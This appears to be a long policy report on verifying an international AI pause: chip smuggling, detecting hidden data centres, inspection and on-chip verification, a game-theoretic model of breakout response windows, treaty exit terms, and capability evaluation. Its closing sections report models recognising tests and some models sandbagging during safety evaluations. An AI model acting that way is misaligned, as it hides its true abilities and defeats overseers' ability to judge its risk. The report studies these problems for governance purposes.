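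Even a manufacturer can struggle to find its chips after selling them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After further visits, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it had found. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

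Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

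Investigators can find discrepancies by comparing records from different organisations. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. According to Grunewald, these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data to identify likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities.

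A finished model may also give clues about the chips its developer used. In November 2026, researchers reported fingerprints of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such fingerprints would not prove smuggling, since Chinese companies have also rented such chips in other countries, and doing so has generally been legal.

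### What satellites and electricity records can show

The size of a hidden site largely determines whether anyone can find it from outside. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat. This usually takes cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look out of place on a building that needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. A smaller site can use the same cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings.

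Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. The table combines their description of each size of site with the time a site of that size would need to reach two possible treaty limits, at the speed MIRI used for its 16-chip limit.

| H100-equivalents | Signs visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
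|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 116 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant; about 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | Cooling for about 100 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |

The prospects for detection are fairly encouraging under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a cheating state would need either a site large enough to see or several years to complete a banned run. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, a single container of chips could complete one in about four months, and satellites would not detect it.

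Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine one by one, although some cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw large, steady amounts of power. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use a similar amount. Foreign investigators would usually need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

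Chips are harder to find and check when a state deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can completely rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

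Whistleblowers may reveal what satellites miss. A large project needs builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. A smaller site employs fewer people, so a whistleblower is also less likely.

### Training spread over many sites

The times in the table assume that each site works alone. Developers have traditionally kept the chips for a training run close together because the chips need to exchange large amounts of data over very fast cables. Newer methods require much less communication because each site can train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with those from other sites.

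*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer using ordinary internet connections and sites too small to require registration under the MIRI draft. With up to two years for each run, the developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million, and 10^26 with $3.8 billion.

The largest run is less threatening than its FLOP count suggests, because training across many small sites wastes computation. Rahman calculates that the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. Investigators would also have a good chance of noticing a purchase of chips worth billions of dollars. A $1.6 million purchase would be much easier to miss, so distributed training is a greater problem for a strict treaty like MIRI's than for one that limits only the largest runs.

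Rahman's figures are projections from experiments, most of which were much smaller. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that by mid-2025, startups had pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. Large developers had already trained several frontier models across multiple data centres, but these were big sites with fast connections. Kryś and colleagues were unsure whether training over slow connections could keep up with the frontier.

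Negotiators could respond by requiring smaller clusters to be registered, but inspectors would then have to visit more small sites. Rahman recommends limits on a cluster's total memory, which MIRI has also proposed. Rahman also recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic typical of distributed training, but thinks a competent adversary might disguise it.

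### Counting and inspecting declared chips

Once a state has declared its chips, inspectors can visit the data centres, compare serial numbers with the register and check that nobody has removed or added any. Cameras and seals can help between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as available now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour. Inspection also shows only how much work the chips could have done.

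According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would also need to confirm that a declared model came from the training the developer described, and that it has the properties the treaty requires, such as a particular result on a safety test. They would also need to account for everything else the data centre did, since a developer could report one run truthfully and leave out another. The study covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which inspectors can oversee without intruding on smaller projects.

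Suppose a developer declares the training run from the previous section, which ran 20,000 chips for 87 days and took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Power meters in the data centre would give inspectors an independent estimate of how much computation the chips had done. If the readings implied 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to explain the extra 10^25. Inspectors would also have to allow for error in the estimate. A 5% error would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is unimportant under a 10^26 limit but enough for three banned runs under MIRI's limit.

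Software classifiers can help identify what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. In one test, using data from a cooperative computing centre, a classifier recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested whether such classifiers work against a developer trying to fool them.

### Checking the work without copying it

Inspectors could learn more by recording the data that chips exchange. Network taps, small devices on the cables between chips, could copy this traffic without relying on the chips' own reports. Both states would examine the taps before installation. The recordings would contain valuable secrets, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes separating the collection of evidence from its evaluation.

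Under such a system, the inspected state could keep the recordings. A device would calculate a hash of each recording and give only the hash to the inspectors. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Later, the inspectors would choose recordings at random, and the state would bring those recordings to a computer with no outside connection. The computer would check that they matched the hashes and the declared work. The inspectors would take away only the result. This should protect most secrets if both sides trust the computer and the room it is in.

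Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during the run and commit to each one with a hash. Inspectors would choose a checkpoint, repeat the declared training from that point, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. They could do this in the jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

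If the developer in the example divided its run into 1,000 equal segments, inspectors might repeat 20 of them. They would have about an 88% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 100 segments, but only an 18% chance if it had falsified 10. The check would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five weeks on 1,000 chips. Checking shorter segments would take less computation.

When inspectors repeat a training run, small differences in the order of calculations can change the result slightly, so they have to accept some variation. A dishonest developer might also prepare code or data that passes the check but misrepresents the real run. Baker and colleagues list tests for this among the unsolved research problems. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim being proved could avoid the need for a shared data centre, but so far they are too inefficient for large training runs.

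The chips could also provide the evidence themselves. A manufacturer can build a secret key into each chip, and the chip can use it to sign a report of the software it is running. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the model or its data. The H100 already has a version of this feature to protect customers who share computers in the cloud. As of April 2026, however, it did not work for jobs that used more than one chip, and frontier training uses thousands. It also does not protect against an owner who physically tampers with the chip.

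Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturer. The Chinese government might suspect that an American company had hidden a backdoor in its chips, and Americans might suspect the same of Chinese companies. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning chips and comparing them with published designs, but nobody has developed a reliable way to do this for large numbers of AI chips.

Inspectors can also interview the people who work in data centres. Engineers who answer separately may contradict one another or the written record. Interviews need no new technology and reveal no more than the questions require. But a government could choose a few loyal employees for a secret run, coach them on what to say, and hide the run from everyone else.

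### Why six kinds of evidence may be better than one

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six approaches, which they call layers. If fully developed, each could provide meaningful evidence of compliance by itself, and together they would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Approach | Main weakness | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | States must trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing | Basic features on current chips, but no version secure enough for rivals |
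| Network taps | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip | Some possible components; no proven system for checking a whole cluster |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated work | Needs trusted computers and tests for falsified data | Power meters and early research on repeating training |
| Whistleblower programmes | A small, loyal group may stay silent | Programmes in other fields; states could start now |
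| Staff interviews | People may lie successfully | Precedents in other kinds of inspection |
| National intelligence | Other states may be unable to check the evidence | Intelligence agencies already do this work |

The value of combining several approaches depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three approaches each have a 60% chance of catching a violation. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If the same flaw can defeat all three, the chance could be as high as 40%.

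The six approaches would not be completely independent. Network taps and repeated training may rely on the same trusted computers, so a hidden flaw in those computers could weaken both. Interviews, whistleblowing and some intelligence work all depend on people who know about the violation. Evidence from staff and evidence from machines are less likely to fail together, which is a good reason to use both.

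Only the three approaches that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found plausible answers to every practical obstacle they identified. However, they warn that states could probably get around the technical approaches until researchers solve the remaining problems. They recommend running pilot projects and having outside experts try to defeat the systems. The systems could also expose private information or concentrate power, they say, so any feature that lets one party shut down another's chips should require several parties' approval.

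In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they consider complementary. Inspections and interviews would count as oversight, repeating training to confirm a developer's claim as a form of proof, and secure chips and monitoring devices as infrastructure. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. They want rivals to develop them in ways both sides can trust, since a state is unlikely to rely on a device that only its opponent has examined.

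In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it is already building verification tools, but needs governments and companies to decide which claims they most want to check. One tool might confirm that a data centre is running a model that passed certain tests, and another that a developer is training with agreed code and data. Amodo has an interest in promoting such tools, but is right that engineers can't finish some of them until negotiators choose the rules.

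### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on chips. Some appear at more than one level, because a simple version may be available long before one that could withstand a hostile government.

| Rating | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Physical inspection, trade data, power monitoring, cloud companies' records, export controls |
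| Near-term engineering | Chip registers, software location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations inside the chip, proving how a model was trained, tamper-resistant monitoring processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve, limits built into chips on how they connect |

The paper lists six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Two are available now: physical inspection, and factory monitoring paired with restrictions on chip-making equipment. The other four (on-chip counting, proof of training, monitoring processors and off-switches) still need research and development.

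On-chip counting still needs a lot of work. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner might be able to alter the results. A more secure design would seal the AI chip in a case with a separate processor that could monitor the chip's instructions and data. Nobody has built this design or tested it against physical attacks, and researchers don't know how much it would slow the chip.

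According to the paper, chips probably cannot be made completely tamper-proof. A government with an advanced laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The aim should be for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. A hidden change at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

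The paper cites an estimate that on-chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2026, they would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Under the paper's pessimistic assumptions, by about 2032 governments could no longer require every manufacturer to include such features, because chip production would have spread to too many countries and training to too many small sites. Under its optimistic assumptions, this would happen around 2036.

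Until then, inspectors could use the cruder methods in the MIRI draft, such as watching owners switch the chips off, which Barnett treats as a last resort.

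## Would a violation be found in time to respond?

Discovering a secret training run achieves little if the other states learn of it too late to act. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that the debate on disarmament dwelt on how to detect violations, "yet detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in Roberts, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*). In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. One such consequence was that the injured country would restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, which for an AI pause means restarting its own development. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) includes in its test of a verifiable treaty whether the other parties can act soon enough to reverse the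 damage.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. If one of them breaks the agreement, the other has a limited time to respond before it loses its position. Gan calls this time the response window and tries to estimate its length.

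### How long a lead lasts after a halt

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, for AI that can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's rate of progress in month t is:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research. Its speed depends on a starting value, a, and grows at rate γ as the follower adds computing power. It also rises with F_B, through the function φ, because better models speed up research. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge the follower gets from the leader, for instance by copying its algorithms. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap each month and stops once the follower catches up.

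If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. When own research runs at a constant speed, this formula gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, catching up takes about twice as long as the lag, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months. Gan started from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up and calculated that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

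During the pause, both countries' capabilities stay fixed, but they keep accumulating chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. If the follower breaks out at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it breaks out 24 months into the pause, it takes only 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

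### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether both governments would accept the monitoring needed to deter a breakout. Each government gets 2.5 units of value if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, while a country that waits as its rival breaks out gets 0.6. These figures combine the value of survival, the value of controlling powerful AI, the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. For a mutual pause, for example, Gan sets survival at 1, half the control of powerful AI at 2, the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the cost of pausing at 0.2, which gives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

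Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, and both countries then get the racing value of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give that country only 0.6.

Call the cooperative value C, the breakout value B and the racing value R. If the response window is w months and each unit of monitoring costs η, the two countries can sustain a pause only if:

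η × ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] ÷ w ≤ C − R

The cost of enough monitoring to deter a breakout must not exceed what a country gains from cooperating instead of racing. Gan measures monitoring by the expected number of findings per month and sets η at 27. The condition is then 27 × 0.383 ÷ w ≤ 1.5, where w is the window in months, so the window must be at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that in month 18.9.

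| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying them would leave each country with a payoff of 0.699, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing. A fixed detection deadline would also fail. Under a one-year deadline, inspectors could take ten months to find a breakout that began at month 12, but the follower would have overtaken the leader after 8.61 months.

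Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. At the start of the pause, just enough monitoring to deter a breakout would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough in the model because Gan assumes that governments care only about the average result. A government that insisted on catching 90% of breakouts in time would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

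### What would make the pause last longer

Gan varies the example in several ways.

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
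| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

With matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify that it does. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breaking out less tempting and lets both countries accept more monitoring, but the follower would catch up just as quickly.

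If monitoring costs half as much, the pause is sustainable until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36 months remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, which they lack even on the first day.

### Which numbers are assumptions

These dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. As an illustration, the same post uses 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale at full speed, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Gan chose the growth of compute, the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month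 window for responding to a breakout by the leader. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

Some of these choices matter much more than others. Doubling the 18 months to 36 moves the last sustainable month only from 18.9 to 19.1. But if compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last sustainable month falls to 10.9.

A threat to restart deters a breakout only when the risk of catastrophe from a race falls within a certain range. In the game, this risk is 40% if both countries race, whereas Gan's own simulation of the same scenario gives 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the pause is then sustainable only until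 month 10.4. When Gan instead lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the pause is sustainable only until month 0.1.

### When the rivals are more alike

A follower that relies more on its own research catches up with a halted leader sooner, because diffusion fades as the gap closes while its own research continues undiminished. If it has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's standard cost, the two countries could never sustain a pause. At half that cost, they could sustain one for only about five months, according to Gan's formula.

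The main example may already underestimate China. Its follower does only as much research as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. According to the UN's scientific panel, China has about a fifth as much computing power as the United States in the largest AI supercomputers. In the case Gan tests that is closest to that ratio, the follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to about 18% of the leader's compute. The follower's catch-up time then starts at 7.6 months, and the pause is sustainable only until month 2.5. Either China gets far less frontier research out of its chips than the United States does, or a year is too long an estimate.

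If the two countries have equal capability, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately. Whether a pause is sustainable then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other country can no longer recover. If a six-month lead is enough, no pause is sustainable at the standard cost, but if it takes 12 months, the pause is sustainable until month 12.4.

Unequal stakes matter too. If a race would give the leader 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last sustainable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

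### Would freezing compute stop the clock?

In the model, a violation would be found in time to respond. Gan's proof that the window must shrink requires the follower's research capacity to keep growing. Halving that growth lengthens the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 13.3 months. Stopping the growth would lengthen the catch-up time further and keep it constant for as long as both countries observed the freeze.

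*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), by the research group Forethought, gives a separate reason to consider a freeze. Under Plan A, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while software progress paused. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. Progress that would once have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so even a few days' delay in detecting a breakout might be too long. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could cause very fast progress after an agreement ends.

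Forethought's windows are much shorter than Gan's because it considers a longer build-up of chips and a pause that starts closer to superintelligence. They may be too short. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed time, however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more compute won't deliver it on the first day.

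A freeze on chips also wouldn't stop algorithms from improving. Under Plan A, developers would publish new methods and an international body would ban the dangerous ones, so a cheating state could gain a large advantage by using all the banned methods at once. The MIRI draft restricts the research itself, but inspectors would struggle to check compliance. If hidden or unused improvements in algorithms were worth a threefold increase in compute each year, the rate MIRI uses, they would shorten the window almost as quickly as Gan's fourfold yearly growth in chips.

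Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy expensive data centres. It acknowledges two serious drawbacks. Software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and it may be safer to raise capability with large models whose reasoning people can read than with smaller models whose reasoning they can't.

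### What Gan leaves out

The cost of monitoring in the game includes only resources. Gan notes that it leaves out the harm to security from openness, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that harm would put a second limit on monitoring, and the countries might reach it first. By month 18, they need about 70% more monitoring than at the start. If the extra access exposed too many military secrets, the pause would fail before month 18.9, even if inspections were cheaper.

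Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. But an accused state could deny the evidence, and its rivals might spend much of the time available to respond arguing about it. A false alarm could also make a country restart when nobody had cheated.

Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability scale first. The breakout would be decisive only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps militarily.

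The game leaves out some factors that could make agreement easier. For example, it covers a single round of decisions, but countries that expect to renew an agreement have more reason to keep it. Even where a pause is sustainable, mutual racing is also a stable outcome, so Gan shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict that governments will choose it.

### How an agreement should end

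A state can also resume development openly by leaving the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a limit on training compute agreed by NATO members and China, under which no party could switch off another's chips. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

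Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke leaves the conditions until later because it is hard to judge whether those that best track the danger have been met. A council of experts might say when AI had become safe enough, but governments could disagree with its assessment. An absence of serious incidents is easier to check but proves little about stronger models, and someone who wanted to prolong the limit could stage one.

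A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing to sprint. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing throughout the pause. Extending the model's equation to the end of a five-year pause gives a catch-up time of about one month, so a state that expected others to sprint would have very little time to react.

Finke would let a state withdraw during the term because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. This period is based on a scenario in which an outsider has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to stay ahead. But a member that already has idle chips doesn't need to build anything, and four months is longer than Gan's window late in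 a long pause. The notice would protect the others only if the departing state waited out the four months.

Finke thinks states will want to be able to withdraw because their views on AI may change quickly, and that a state with too little freedom is more likely to break the rules. But withdrawal clauses have caused distrust, because the departing state decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. If no outsider could reach the AI frontier, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. States could still end the agreement by unanimous consent, and international law allows withdrawal after some fundamental and unforeseen changes of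 circumstances.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder by requiring a departing state to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI clusters. This would better protect the remaining members if the departing state obeyed. A state in a hurry might stop complying instead, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, rather than giving the three months' notice required for withdrawal.

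## Can countries measure dangerous capability in the same way?

Several of the agreements described so far depend on testing models as well as counting chips. Under the Strategic Foresight Group's compact, developers would test models before release. Under Finke's agreement, governments would have to judge how dangerous AI still was before raising the limit. Governments can rely on one another's tests only if a model would get roughly the same result in each country. In 2026 a model's result still depended heavily on who tested it and how.

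### From a threat to a verdict

Suppose two governments agree to restrict any model that could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Evaluators can't measure that directly, so they begin with a threat scenario that describes the attacker, the help a model could give and the steps that lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining such scenarios with estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

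In a hypothetical attack with three steps, a novice who reaches each step completes it 50%, 20% and 10% of the time, respectively, so the whole attempt succeeds 1% of the time. A model that raised the success rate on the second step to 60% would triple the overall chance of success to 3%, while one that raised the rate on the first, easiest step to 90% would increase it only to 1.8%. Evaluators therefore learn most by testing the steps where people usually fail.

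Next they design a task that stands in for the dangerous work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a threat simulation in which novices attempt a mock version of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without the model. Such simulations are slow and expensive, so evaluators also use automated evaluations, which a computer can repeat and score without a person judging each answer. Another language model often does the scoring, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

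Evaluators then have to get the model to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. They may give it software tools, reword their instructions, let it reason for longer, or ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. They can also give it several attempts at each task. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. The 10% figure applies if an attacker gets only one chance, but the 65% figure is more relevant if the attacker can try ten times and can tell when an attempt has worked.

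Scoring is easy when software can check the result, such as whether a model has broken into a test computer. It is harder when the answer is a laboratory plan that may not work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two institutes that used different models to grade a task requiring judgement could give the same answers different scores.

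Finally, somebody has to interpret the scores. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 18 of 100 succeed with it. The model appears to add 8 percentage points to the success rate, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18. One government could correctly conclude that the model had no statistically significant effect, and another could correctly conclude that it might nearly triple the number of novices who succeed.

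Nuclear engineers have an established way to estimate risk from test results. Since a 1975 study of reactor safety, they have broken possible accidents down into smaller failures and given each a probability. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works when engineers can say in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but does not define them, and there is no consensus on what they are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for narrower systems, before frontier AI existed.

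### Why one model gets different scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, which runs the test. A rule for models scoring above 80% would cover Astra in a laboratory that used the adapted setup but not in one that used the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so the choice of setup can also change which model looks stronger.

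As with ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't test for anything dangerous, evaluators must choose between a common setup and a tailored one when they test an AI agent (a system that plans and uses tools) for skill at cyberattacks. A common setup allows fair comparisons, but a tailored one gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve, which is usually the more important question for a safety rule.

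METR's measure of AI agents has a related problem. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of frontier models has doubled about every four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

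Suppose a treaty restricted models with a time horizon above ten hours. A model that METR measured at eight hours would fall below the limit, but allowing for failed human attempts would raise its time horizon to between 10.2 and 11.8 hours. Whether the treaty restricted the model would therefore depend on how evaluators treated those failed attempts.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could help governments track how fast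 AI is advancing, but they would be a poor basis for a legal limit.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) cites figures from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, for which the company checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. Such signs appeared in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests seem to have re-created sessions from real use inside OpenAI, and only 0.76% of the original sessions contained such reasoning, so Astra apparently noticed something artificial in some of the copies.

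Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is 33.8%. Each company used its own tests, so this doesn't show that Fable is better than Astra at spotting tests.

A model's written reasoning may also fail to show some of its awareness of being tested. Iyer cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11% to 2.3%, while detection of tests, when evaluators asked about it afterwards, rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that models were becoming less aware of tests.

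A model can recognise a test without hiding its abilities. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to evidence that some models have begun to sandbag, or underperform during safety testing, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Sandbagging and weak elicitation both make a model look safer than it is, and few errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. A government therefore has more reason to believe another country's finding that a model is dangerous than a finding that it is safe.

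### Tests that models outgrow

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, one model had a perfect score. Evaluators need a harder test to distinguish between models that get everything right.

METR has added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because evaluators have to find skilled people who will spend days or weeks on them. AI can't yet write good tests either. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

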